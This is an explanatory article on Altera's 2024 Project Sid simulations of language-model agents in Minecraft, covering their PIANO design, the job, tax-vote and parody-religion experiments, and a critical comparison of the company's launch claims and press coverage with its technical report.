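# Project Sid: Altera's 2024 experiment with hundreds of AI agents in Minecraft

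## The agents Altera built, 2023 to 2024

Project Sid was a series of simulations in 2024 in which the startup Altera put groups of AI agents, from ten to about a thousand at a time, into the video game Minecraft. Each agent was a program that controlled one character by repeatedly asking a language model what to do or say and carrying out the answer. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt, which is the text it receives. Altera mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the prompts included each agent's character traits, goals and notes.

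Altera published its results in a technical report on 31 October 2024. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reported that the agents took up different jobs, voted to change a tax law and spread a parody religion. Such claims depend on emergent behaviour, a group pattern that arises from the agents' interaction and that no agent's instructions describe. Whether a result is emergent depends on what the prompts already contained.

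### The Stanford precursor

Researchers at Stanford and Google had built a smaller society of this kind the year before. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 agents that ran on ChatGPT for two days of game time in Smallville, a cartoon town reminiscent of The Sims. Each agent started with a one-paragraph biography, which the program split into separate memories. The agent then logged everything it perceived.

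The full log was too long for a prompt, so the program scored every memory by how recently the agent had last used it, how important the language model rated it on a scale of 1 to 10, and how close its meaning was to the current situation. It scaled each score to between 0 and 1, added the three, and put the memories with the highest totals into the prompt. Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions, called reflections, from recent memories. The program stored these in the log along with the model's plans for the day.

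In the best-known result, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and five of the twelve she had invited came. When the researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Park and colleagues called such behaviour "emergent rather than pre-programmed". They had written in the idea of the party and the crush that led one guest to bring another, but the agents invited guests, decorated and turned up without being scripted to do so.

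Some of the sociability probably came from the language model. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even a networking event or a Shakespeare reading that did not fit her character. Park and colleagues suspected that this was caused by the training that makes chat models polite and helpful. They also cautioned that verbs such as "decide" are shorthand and "do not imply genuine agency".

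The researchers ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. One hundred people ranked interview answers for believability. Answers from the full design rated highest, at 29.9 on a scale derived from the rankings. The rating fell to 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 without access to the log. Answers that paid human workers wrote in the agents' voices scored 23.0. Simulating two game days took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in language model fees.

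### From MIT to Altera

Robert Yang, a computational neuroscientist and assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to make such agents cheaper and fast enough to talk with people. *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023), a paper his group released in October, described a design that cost, by the group's own estimate, 30 to 100 times less to run than the Stanford one. The design saved money by calling the language model less often. A module called the cognitive controller, after the role of the brain's prefrontal cortex, chose a general course of action, such as talking, and a subgoal. The agent then kept to that course until a check that needed little computation, such as a timer or a detector of repetitive conversation, ended it. A separate module updated a running summary of recent events at its own, slower pace.

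The researchers tested the agents in a murder mystery. In a group of nine, the agent playing the police officer named the murderer as prime suspect within 15 minutes more than 60% of the time. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the running summary or the system that condensed old memories. Project Sid kept both the controller and the practice of running modules at different speeds.

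Yang closed the MIT laboratory in December 2023 and founded Altera with Andrew Ahn, Shuying Luo and Nico Christie. The following May, Altera (2024) announced a $9 million seed round led by Patron and First Spark Ventures, which brought its total funding to $11.1 million. First Spark is the deep-tech fund of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, according to a TechCrunch story that Digital Media Wire quoted.

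Altera's stated aim was to build "digital humans", which it described as "machines with fundamental human qualities". When Kevin Mitchell asked Yang what this meant, in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* (2025), Yang said the phrase was literal and included emotion, desire and consciousness, because people would find it hard to work with very powerful machines without them. The same aim led Altera from single agents to societies. In its post *What is Project Sid?*, the company argued that relationships between people capture some of the most critical aspects of humanity, so building digital humans meant building societies of them.

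### Minecraft as text

Minecraft suits this work because it has no set goal or story. Players gather materials from a large world of blocks, make tools, build, trade and talk, and many of them can share one server. Competence is also easy to measure, because better items depend on a chain of earlier ones. To mine diamonds, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron smelted in a furnace with coal. Mining the iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and mining the stone requires a wooden one.

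Altera connected the agents to the game through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for programming Minecraft bots, so the agents never saw the screen. Mineflayer keeps track of nearby creatures, blocks and the character's inventory, and can make the character walk, dig, craft or open a chest. Yang told Mitchell that the library maps the game's internal codes to English words. If the character is holding a pickaxe, the prompt can contain the word "pickaxe", and the language model already has a lot of information about pickaxes from its training. Each agent had to build up its own notes about things absent from the training data, such as the other agents.

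This shortcut let Altera skip the problem of vision, but Ahn and colleagues list the lack of vision and spatial reasoning as the primary limitation of their agents, which navigated poorly and had trouble with joint tasks such as constructing a building.

### How PIANO works

Altera named its agent design PIANO, short for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration, although Ahn and colleagues sometimes write "Input" instead of "Information".

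Most agents of the time worked through their steps in a fixed order, so an agent in the middle of planning could not respond to an attack. PIANO instead runs about ten modules at the same time, including memory, talking, skill execution, goal generation, social awareness (interpreting other agents' behaviour towards this one) and action awareness (checking whether the last action worked). Many modules use the same language model with different prompts, while others are small, fast neural networks that handle reflexes. No module keeps information between calls. Each reads what it needs from a shared record, the agent state, and writes its results back there, so a slow module never holds up a fast one.

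Running modules side by side can break what Ahn and colleagues call coherence, the agreement between what an agent says and what it does. In their example, an agent named Bob asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module answers "Sure thing!" while her action module, in a separate call to the language model, chooses to go exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received. Such errors also spread, because every statement can end up in an agent's notes and from there in later prompts. An agent that has claimed to be eating a bagel may later conclude from its own words that it doesn't need food.

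PIANO handles Bob's request in this order:

1. The modules write what they have to the agent state: the request, Abby's inventory, her current goal, her opinion of Bob.
2. A filter, the information bottleneck, passes on only part of that record.
3. The Cognitive Controller reads the filtered summary and makes one decision, for example to hand over the pickaxe.
4. The controller broadcasts the decision to the other modules. The talking module receives it in its prompt and agrees to Bob's request; the skill module turns it into movements in the game.

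If the controller had decided to explore, the talking module would have received that decision instead, and Abby would probably have refused. Refusal wouldn't have been certain because the decision strongly influences what the talking module says but doesn't fully determine it. Altera also deliberately left some speech independent of action. Its post on the project describes modules that let agents chat about hopes and dreams without any link to what they are doing.

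The filter keeps irrelevant information from the controller, and it also lets Altera's engineers influence what information reaches it. Ahn and colleagues note that the engineers could make an agent highly sociable by always letting social information through.

A simpler remedy would be a single call to the language model that produces speech and action together. Altera grants that this works but rejects it because it would not scale to a body with gaze, facial expression and separate limbs. That objection is stronger for robots and animated characters than for Minecraft agents, which have little to coordinate beyond their chat and actions. Altera also never measured how much the controller improved coherence. Even the stripped-down "baseline" agent used for comparison kept the controller, along with memory and skills, so no experiment shows what PIANO agents would do without the controller.

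Yang used boredom to explain to Mitchell how an inner state reaches the controller. The program keeps a single number that rises with time. Whenever something happens, the program uses a language model to judge whether it was interesting, and if so the number falls. When the number passes a threshold that Altera chose, the controller receives only the message "You feel bored", not the number, and can then choose something new to do. Yang calls this filter a "consciousness bottleneck", after neuroscience theories that information becomes conscious once the brain makes it widely available. Yang declined to claim that the agents are conscious.

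### Tests of single agents

Before studying groups, Ahn and colleagues tested whether agents could make progress alone. They placed 25 agents in one world, too far apart to meet, with empty inventories and instructions to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes, the agents had collected an average of 17 different kinds of item. Results varied widely, mainly because some agents started in areas rich in resources and others in caves they first had to escape. A few found fewer than five kinds, while the best found 30 to 40, which the researchers compare to the performance of a human player with some experience of the game.

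In an ablation, Altera tested the action awareness module, which compares the expected result of an action with the observed one. Without this check, an agent may go on as if it had crafted a tool when the crafting failed. Over five repeated simulations, agents with the module collected more items than agents without it. The paper shows this gain only as curves on a graph and gives no number for it in the text.

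In a longer test, 49 agents played for four hours. Together they collected about 320 of the roughly 1,000 kinds of item in Minecraft, far more than any single agent did, and then stopped finding new ones. They found diamonds, which earlier researchers had treated as a mark of skill, within about half an hour. Ahn and colleagues could not reach this performance with language models older than GPT-4o.

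The obvious comparison for Altera's agents was Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that wrote its own programs for each task, corrected them when they failed and stored the ones that worked. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported that the agent collected 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting and made a diamond tool in one run out of three. Like Altera's agents, Voyager acted through Mineflayer and received the game as text. Ahn and colleagues write that their best agents collected more items than Voyager but that the two are hard to compare directly. Voyager had the advantages of information about more of the blocks around it and of getting its whole inventory back after dying. Its makers also measured progress in rounds of prompting, while Altera used time. Altera had been less careful in May, when it announced its funding and presented its agent as having matched Voyager's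 diamond pickaxe milestone with a much cheaper model.

### Tests of social perception

Altera found that agents advanced fastest through the game's tools when they talked little and stuck to their own goals, but that these agents then failed at tasks that needed cooperation. It responded by having agents keep their own goals while paying attention to others. The agents were friendly partly because of their prompts. "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social," Yang told Mitchell.

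Ahn and colleagues began with one agent in a room with three characters. One of them, Lila, spoke affectionately, then with annoyance, then affectionately again. A language model scored the agent's notes about Lila from 0 for hate to 10 for love. The scores followed her changes of mood only when the agent had its social awareness module.

In the next test, a chef had a limited supply of bread, chicken and cooked salmon to give to four hungry characters, who liked or disliked the chef to different degrees. Over six repeats, the chef gave more food to the characters it thought valued it most. Altera takes this as evidence that an agent can read others' feelings and act on them. However, Altera's graph plots the food against the chef's own feelings towards each character, not its estimate of their feelings towards it, and Altera reports no run of this test without the social module. One would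 also expect the same result from any language model with notes on who had been kind and who had been rude.

In the largest test, Altera put 50 agents with distinct personalities into a Minecraft world for over four hours, or twelve days of game time, to see whether likeable agents came to be liked. The agents were free to choose what to do and whom to talk to. Each agent wrote summaries of the others, and a language model turned these into scores for each agent's "perceived" likeability. For "true" likeability, the model scored the list of traits that Altera had written for the agent. Altera then fitted a straight line to the two sets of scores, including only agents about whom at least five others had formed a view.

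The correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The slope is how much perceived likeability rises for each extra point of true likeability. It would be 1 if the agents had judged one another exactly right. The last two columns below come from the fitted lines.

| Agents | r | Slope | Perceived score at a true score of 2 | Perceived score at a true score of 8 |
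|---|---|---|---|---|
| With social modules | 0.81 | 0.37 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Without social modules | 0.62 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

A six-point difference in character thus corresponded to a 2.2-point difference in reputation with the social modules and a 1.0-point difference without them. The agents ranked one another fairly well, but even with the modules their ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. Among agents with at least eleven observers, the correlation reached 0.91 but the slope stayed at 0.37, so averaging many opinions removed noise without spreading the ratings further apart.

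The social modules' advantage looks solid, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two slopes, 0.27 to 0.48 and 0.09 to 0.23, do not overlap. But the intervals assume that each agent is independent, and agents in the same world can gossip, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge.

The "true" scores also call for caution, because the same prompt to a language model produced both them and the perceived scores, and no human judged either. Any bias in how the model rates likeability would affect both sets of scores and could raise the correlation. This cannot easily explain the gap between the two groups of agents, because the scoring was the same for both. But it means the 0.81 is evidence only that traits Altera wrote into an agent's prompt left a trace in other agents' notes that a language model could recover.

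## The experiments on jobs, taxes and religion, October 2024

Altera then tested whether groups of agents would divide up work, obey and amend a law, and pass on ideas. The appendices to *Project Sid* include many of the prompts, so readers can compare what the agents did with what Altera had told them.

### Jobs

For the experiment on jobs, Altera put 30 agents in one Minecraft village for 20 minutes and ran each version three times. The agents started with nothing, but their memories held the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave with ores and the town hall. All of them preferred to work alone and liked to let others know what they were doing. Their shared goal was to survive together and create an efficient village.

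Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent generated a "social goal", such as gathering oak planks for a shelter, which influenced what it did next. After the run, GPT-4o inferred a job from each set of five goals. An agent whose goals were repeatedly about the food supply, for example, was labeled a farmer.

The villages had farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept the same job over time. When Altera removed the social awareness module, which let agents build profiles of one another, the agents took on much more similar jobs and no longer kept them.

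Altera measured the variety of jobs as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents in a job and the sum runs over all jobs. If 30 agents spread evenly over six jobs, each share is 1/6 and the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58. With 25 farmers and 5 miners it is 0.65, and with 30 farmers it is zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which agent does which job, so a village where everyone swapped jobs each minute could score as high as a stable one. The evidence that jobs lasted comes from separate plots of each agent's job over time.

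Some of that stability comes from the prompt for social goals, which included an instruction to keep the current subgoal unless the agent had none or had accomplished it. A typical subgoal, "Ensure a stable food supply", is never finished, so an agent that followed the instruction would remain a farmer. The instruction may not have been enough by itself, since agents without the social module kept changing jobs. But Altera prints only one version of the prompt and does not say whether those agents received it.

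The variety of jobs is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. The prompt showed each agent what the others were doing but didn't tell it to choose something different. The agents' preference for working alone may have pushed them toward different jobs. Still, the ablation supports Altera's main point that copies of one language model with the same traits and goal made similar choices unless they had information about one another.

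Altera's standard was that specialisation should arise "without explicit direction or constraints", but the prompt contained at least one constraint: "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder." Builders still appear in Altera's analysis of the results, so either some agents chose the job anyway or GPT-4o labelled agents with similar goals as builders.

In two further versions, Altera changed only the shared goal. Agents told to create a military society with strong defences took jobs such as scout and strategist, while those told to create an artistic village took jobs such as curator and collector. This shows that the agents could break a broad instruction into suitable tasks, but it is weaker evidence that a society of agents can find its own structure, because the theme came from the prompt.

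Altera also found that the agents' actions matched their jobs. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, fishers crafted rods and boats, and guards crafted fences. But Altera may have overstated how exclusive these actions were to each job, because it rescaled the counts both within each job and across jobs to stop very common actions from dominating. After such rescaling, an action that one guard took once and no other agent took would look like a speciality of guards.

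GPT-4o alone assigned the job labels, and Altera concedes that some could have been different. Its example of an engineer is an agent working on automated farming, which could equally count as a farmer, and each such choice changes the entropy calculated from the labels.

A later experiment, El Kandoussi's *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), used stronger checks. It put different language models into group chats with prompts that contained only their own nickname and the names of the others. Two AI judges from different companies coded each of 13,786 messages for behaviour such as leading or agreeing, and a label counted only if both chose it. A person then coded 609 messages and found that the judges had systematically mistaken messages that tagged everyone for attempts to cover for a crashed agent. Altera reports no comparable human check, so a similar mistake could have gone unnoticed.

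El Kandoussi also ran the models alone, and only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the coded traits, compared with 64.3% in groups. Groups made up of copies of one model behaved much more uniformly than mixed groups, which makes the variety in Altera's villages more notable. But El Kandoussi studied conversation styles, which may not follow the same pattern as jobs in a village with different resources to gather.

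### Taxes

The tax experiment had 29 agents. Twenty-five were ordinary citizens with occupations such as builder, three were influencers prompted to argue for higher or lower taxes, and one was an election manager, placed far from the village. Altera wrote the first constitution, which required citizens to pay 20% of their inventory. In each tax season, the agents received a signal and had 20 seconds to put items into a community chest.

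A run lasted 1,200 seconds, with a change in the law halfway through:

| Time in seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 600 | Five tax seasons under the 20% law, one every 120 seconds |
| 300 | Citizens and influencers commented on the constitution |
| 360 | The election manager turned their comments into amendments |
| 420 | Citizens voted on the amendments |
| 480 | The manager finished counting the votes and rewriting the constitution |
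| 600 | All agents received the new constitution |
| 600 to 1,200 | Five tax seasons under the new law |

Before the tax law changed, citizens paid about 20% on average, whichever side the influencers were on. In the example run with anti-tax influencers, the new law cut the rate to 5–10% and payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. Altera ran each configuration four times, and average payments moved in the same directions.

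The new tax rate came almost unchanged from a prompt. Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, had the trait "You think 20% is incredibly high and that it should be around 5-10%." Lira, on the pro-tax side, wanted at least 25%. Altera prints the prompt of one citizen, a builder named Axel, and it contains no opinion on taxes. The agents therefore adopted a figure that Altera had given to the campaigners, rather than working one out from their own needs.

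It is also unclear how much persuasion this took. The influencers submitted comments too, and the election manager was prompted to produce amendments that reflected all opinions, so the 5–10% figure could have reached the ballot even if no citizen had repeated it. Citizens still had to approve it, but Altera doesn't report the vote counts.

The wording of the questions may have favoured change. The prompt for comments asked "What should change?" and what limited the agent. The voting prompt told each citizen to "look at all amendment proposals presented to you and vote for them". Taken literally, "vote for them" means approve them, although the next lines offered yes, no or abstain. The prompt also included a sample answer that mixed all three, which a model might copy.

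Altera did not test other wordings, and later research suggests that it should have. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that putting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers across several tasks and languages. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found an even larger effect when models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Changing only the layout of a character description altered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by just one point. A single wording is therefore a weak basis for a general claim, though these results do not show how sensitive GPT-4o's votes were.

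In its best control, Altera froze the constitution while the influencers campaigned and the agents gave feedback as before. Payments stayed the same, which shows that the influencers did not change payments simply by talking to taxpayers, and that the text of the law had to change first.

The citizens obeyed this text without any threat of punishment. Altera left out police because agents that enforced the law would have made the experiment more complex. One citizen guarded the chests in several runs, but Altera describes no penalty for failing to pay. Yang later told Mitchell that the agents obeyed because of the language model's "common sense". The experiment thus tested whether agents would follow a written rule when a signal reminded them, but not whether their society could cope with tax evasion, one of the main problems for real tax systems.

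In another control, Altera removed several modules and found that payments rose after the vote with both kinds of influencer. It concluded that the missing modules were necessary for influence to spread. The paper lists these as the social, goal and grounding modules in one passage, but elsewhere it refers to the stripped-down baseline agent, which would also lack the talking module. If the influencers couldn't talk, that could explain why they persuaded no one. Because Altera removed several modules at once, the control can't show which of them mattered. Altera also doesn't explain why payments rose.

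Every configuration included influencers, so there is no record of what the citizens would have chosen without them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language models, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. The audit accepts assigned traits when they are the subject of the study, so researchers can make agents selfish to learn how selfish agents behave, but not to learn how agents behave in general. By that standard, Altera's prompts are acceptable for testing whether three campaigners can shift a law, but not for showing that the agents would have chosen lower taxes on their own.

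The graphs of the two example runs also make the results look more certain than they are. As in the likeability test, the error bands treat agents who talked to one another as independent observations. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested this assumption with groups of eight copies of one model. After 30 rounds of conversation, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies given the same briefing but no conversation. The difference was small, about 0.18 points per trait, and writing alone produced part of it. Zheng and colleagues still conclude that a group whose members interact should count as one observation. Altera did this when it averaged across runs, which left only four observations for each configuration.

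### Religion

For its study of culture, Altera ran 500 agents for two and a half hours in an area of 1,000 by 1,200 blocks. About 200 started in six towns and the rest in the countryside. A language model generated the names and personalities of all the agents except 20 priests of Pastafarianism, the parody religion also known as the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

Altera wrote the priests' motive to preach into their prompt, which described them as unable to resist inviting others, talented at connecting the religion to people's interests, and determined to spread it as widely as possible. They all started in the town of Meadowbrook and made up more than half of its initial population, since Altera placed 33 agents in each town.

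Altera counted conversions by searching the agents' chat for keywords. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. An agent could move from indirect to direct but could never move back or drop out of the count. The number of converts rose throughout the run and had not levelled off after two hours.

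The number of converts could not fall, whatever the agents came to believe, because an agent kept its convert status even if it never mentioned the subject again. Altera's rule could also count a refusal as a conversion. An agent that told a priest, "No thanks, I don't believe in your Spaghetti Monster," would be recorded as a direct convert, and one that said, "I'm too busy for your pasta party," as an indirect convert.

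The keywords show that the priests' vocabulary spread. Minecraft has no pasta, so agents had little reason to mention it unless another agent had brought it up, although a run without priests would have confirmed this. Altera also traced which agents had heard a keyword before they first used one, and found that priests and converts carried the words to other towns. Some agents kept using the religion's name often, but Altera did not report asking any of them what they believed, and it did not separate those who recruited others from those who only replied. In Smallville, by comparison, the researchers had counted the agents who came to Isabella's party.

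### Memes

Altera used the same run to argue that agents developed a culture of their own. A language model listed 13 "memes", Altera's term for recurring topics, and Altera tracked their keywords over time. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed the environment, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Topics rose and fell at different times in different towns. Agents in the countryside produced fewer memes each than agents in towns, which Altera took as a sign that culture needs a certain population density.

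The difference between town and countryside fits that explanation, but one run cannot establish a threshold or show why the towns differed. Every agent's memory stated that Woodhaven lay in a forest, which could have encouraged talk of ecology without any local tradition. A few agents with mischievous personalities might have been enough to start the pranks in Clearwater.

Altera gives two accounts in *Project Sid* of where the memes came from. In the results, it says that a language model extracted them from the agents' conversations. In the methods section, it describes summarizing the agents' goals and then searching each agent's goal history for keywords. The printed prompt, an instruction to summarize a list of "intents", supports the second account. The difference matters because a conversation can show one agent passing an idea to another, whereas two agents can have similar goals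 without ever meeting, especially if both run on the same language model.

Two entries on the list, the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings, trace back to the priests' prompts, so they were hardly the spontaneous ideas that Altera had contrasted with the religion. Most of the others, such as talent shows, meditation circles, volunteer programmes and vintage fashion, are familiar from human community life and would be common in a language model's training data.

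The last entry is "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which the summary describes as an "error pattern" of relying too much on particular resources. Altera had acknowledged in its launch post that agents were prone to repeating the same action endlessly, and the model that wrote the summary had been prompted to act as an expert in "looping errors". It evidently found one and listed it alongside dance parties and town halls. Altera's method could not reliably distinguish agents repeating a mistake from agents sharing a custom.

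### The thousand-agent runs and Altera's stated limitations

Altera also simulated more than 1,000 agents at once, but these runs overloaded the Minecraft server, and some agents stopped responding at times. It therefore based its findings on religion and memes only on a single run with 500 agents. Altera is less clear about this in the paper's discussion, where it says it had expanded to a thousand agents and begun to explore culture and religion at that scale.

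Nobody outside the company can easily check that run, because the public repository for *Project Sid* contains the paper, a short introduction and an image, but no code or chat logs. With the logs, other researchers could count how many "converts" had refused.

Altera acknowledged that the agents had poor spatial skills and lacked strong innate drives, such as survival, curiosity and community, which it considered necessary for a society to develop. The agents could operate within existing institutions but had little reason of their own to create new ones.

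The most serious limitation is that GPT-4o had learned from human writing, which is full of elections, taxes, occupations and churches. Altera accepts that agents built on such a model cannot show how democracy, money or systems of communication would arise from nothing. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the same doubt about experiments in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions. Those conventions might reflect a real social process, or regularities inherited from the training data. Running more agents for longer would not settle the question, because they would all start with the same human knowledge.

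## The launch claims, the headlines and the sceptics, September 2024 to 2025

Altera announced Project Sid with a video in early September 2024, about eight weeks before it published its methods, prompts and limitations. Until then, journalists and readers had to rely on the stories the company chose to tell.

### The launch video

In the video, Yang called Project Sid "the first-ever agent civilization". Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* summarised its other claims, including a priest who traded more than anyone else because he was bribing townsfolk to convert. CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* also described a market that used gems as money, and two worlds whose leaders were modelled on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Altera's October report supports little of this:

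| Launch claim | What the October report contains |
|---|---|
| A civilization of over 1,000 agents | Findings from groups of up to 500, because larger runs overloaded the server |
| A market with gems as currency | No measure of trade, prices or currency |
| A priest who became the top trader by bribing converts | Counts of religious keywords, but no record of trades or bribes |
| Different laws under Trump and Harris | No such runs, only a tax vote with invented campaigners |
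| 32% of all Minecraft items, five times the record for a single agent | About 320 of roughly 1,000 items, the combined total of 49 agents |

Altera also used the word "civilization" more cautiously in the report. *Project Sid* defines it as an advanced society with specialised roles, organised governance and advances in areas such as science, art and commerce. Altera tested versions of the first two but did not measure science or commerce, and it claimed only "significant milestones towards AI civilizations".

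The comparison of item counts was misleading, because the video seems to have compared a group's total with one agent's. Voyager, the earlier Minecraft agent, had collected 63 items by itself, and 320 is about five times that. Altera ran the 49 agents under the same conditions as its test of single agents, which started too far apart to interact. Such a total can grow simply because agents in different places find different things, although CryptoSlate suggested that the 32% might demonstrate the advantages of collaboration.

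Altera may have had data on the market, since its launch post listed trade activity among the benchmarks it had already used, but the report contains no trade figures. Yang later told Mitchell that there was no agreed way to measure whether agents had a functioning economy. Altera could more easily have tested for a currency, by counting how often agents accepted gems they had no use for and then spent them. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because the computer-controlled villagers in ordinary Minecraft already trade in emeralds, and a language model trained on text about the game would probably associate gems with money.

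The story of the priest is plausible. Altera printed only one priest's configuration, in which the agent started with 16 diamonds and an irresistible urge to invite others to its church. Such an agent might well give some diamonds away. But calling this bribery implies that the gifts caused the conversions. To show that, Altera would have needed to record which agents received gifts, what they received, and what they said about the religion before and after.

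Yang said the agents under Trump passed laws to increase the number of police, while those under Harris focused on criminal justice reform and removed the death penalty. He called this "the first time we see agents can form a democracy and govern themselves". However, Altera had supplied the constitution, as a shared Google Doc, and the means of voting on it. The policies also resemble topics in American news more than the needs of a Minecraft village. A character killed in Minecraft normally comes back to life, so the agents had little reason of their own to debate the death penalty. Altera could have tested how much the names mattered by giving the same instructions to leaders with invented names, but it published no such test.

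Some readers were sceptical from the start. One Slashdot commenter pointed out that Minecraft has no rules for founding a religion and gives players no benefit for joining one. That is a fair objection to the religion experiment, because agents gave up nothing by converting. Another compared the project to Dwarf Fortress, a game that had long simulated societies with economies and wars. The comparison leaves out what was new in Altera's method, since its agents' behaviour came largely from a general language model instead of rules written for each activity. But it is a useful reminder that we can't tell how a simulated society works from how lively it looks on screen.

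A third commenter suspected that the agents had superhuman access to the game. Mineflayer did give them exact information about nearby blocks, but their lack of vision was a handicap.

### Press coverage

The claims grew as others repeated them. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* credited the agents with "total autonomy" and mentioned "crooked priests", when only one priest had used bribes. After the report came out, Schwartz's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* described characters "worshipping an airborne knot of noodles and meatballs", though Altera had counted only how many agents used words such as "spaghetti".

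On 27 November 2024, MIT Technology Review published the article *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own*. According to a passage quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, the agents received "just a nudge through text prompting" and then developed personality traits, preferences and specialist roles "with no further inputs from their human creators".

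Altera had planned much of what happened, so the claim may be true only in the narrow sense that nobody typed instructions to the agents during a run. In the tax experiment, Altera's software called for comments, amendments and a vote at fixed times and signalled every tax season. The appendix prints five prompts for this process, from collecting opinions to rewriting the constitution. In the religion experiment, Altera assigned 20 agents to be priests. The printed configuration lists four traits for a priest, and all four name the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

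Altera or a language model wrote the agents' personalities before the runs began, so the agents did not develop those either. The specialist roles are the best supported of the three items on the magazine's list, because Altera did not assign them.

### Mitchell's favourable reading

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist and geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, made a more careful case for the project. He had seen Yang present it at a 2024 meeting of neuroscientists and AI researchers, and the audience mobbed Yang afterwards. In an essay published with the interview, Mitchell argued that a language model by itself relates words only to other words, and that people supply the connection to the world. Altera had connected the model to an agent that could act. When one agent asks another for a pickaxe, both can use the word for the same object in the game, and the request has consequences. Mitchell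 thought this combination of language and control might be a viable route to artificial general intelligence.

The argument works best for things that exist in the game. An agent that asks for a pickaxe and receives one can then mine stone, even though Mineflayer's programmers matched the object to the English word. The argument also works for taxes, which agents pay by putting items into a chest. It doesn't work for Pastafarianism, because nothing in Minecraft corresponds to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. By Mitchell's reasoning, then, the tax experiment is better evidence than the religion experiment.

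Project Sid is weaker evidence of a route to general intelligence. The agents added to their notes as they played, but the language model did not learn from the game. Mitchell also acknowledged that the experimenters prompted the agents with goals and ideas to encourage interesting social behaviour.

When Yang raised the problem of measuring progress in a society, Mitchell replied that "just the demonstration that these things can emerge" was a benchmark, which makes it important to know whether they did.

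### The torch story

In the same interview, Yang told a story that he counted among the most fun things his team had discovered. While working on Project Sid, Altera ran a standard simulation every day, and its chief technology officer, Shuying Luo, would join the server as a player to check on it. One day she found torches all over the ground. The team spent a long time tracing how they had got there and pieced together this sequence:

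1. Some agents could not find certain villagers, concluded that they were lost and told the mayor.
2. The mayor proposed a search party and told his son about it.
3. The son had recently converted to the pasta religion, whose priest was hosting an event.
4. The son suggested combining the two into a pasta party, at which everyone would plant torches to guide the lost villagers home.
5. He persuaded other agents to join in, and they planted the torches.

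Yang called this "completely emergent". He said Altera had only told the priest to spread the religion and told the mayor, "You're the mayor, you should run the town."

If that account is complete, the story meets a reasonable standard for emergence. No prompt mentioned a search party or torches. The plan also depended on interaction, because it combined the mayor's concern with the priest's event, and only the son linked the two. This is better evidence than the tax vote, in which the new rate closely followed a figure in the influencers' prompts.

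Much of the agents' motivation still came from their prompts. An agent told to run a town has a reason to look for missing residents, and one told to spread a religion has a reason to hold events. Altera also prompted its agents to be sociable. Yang did not explain whether one agent was the mayor's son because Altera had written that into a prompt or because the agents had made it up.

The plan to use torches probably owes a lot to the stories and game guides that language models learn from. A light that guides lost people home is a familiar idea, and Minecraft players often mark paths with torches. But Altera's agents could not see. They could detect a torch only as an item in a text description of nearby blocks, so it would have been a poor beacon for a villager far away.

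The story also doesn't show how often agents cooperate like this. The launch video's narrator said, "We run these worlds every day, and they're always different." Over many runs, some remarkable events are likely to occur by chance. If an event had a 2% chance of happening in any one run, it would have about a 70% chance of happening at least once in sixty daily runs. Luo noticed the torches because they were unusual, and nobody has published how often agents proposed a search party and then forgot about it.

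Another problem is that the team worked backwards, starting from the torches the agents had placed and looking for the conversations that led to them. Altera's agents sometimes said one thing and did another, which is why the company built the Cognitive Controller. An agent might have talked about a beacon but placed torches for some other reason, such as copying its neighbours.

Yang described a method that could help settle this. He said a simulation can be repeated almost exactly if it uses an open-source model with its randomness set to zero and starts from the same world. Researchers could then remove the priest or block the mayor's message to his son and see whether the torches still appeared. Altera mostly used GPT-4o, which is not open-source. The company could still have run the world many times with and without a priest, but it published no such test.

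### The validation critique

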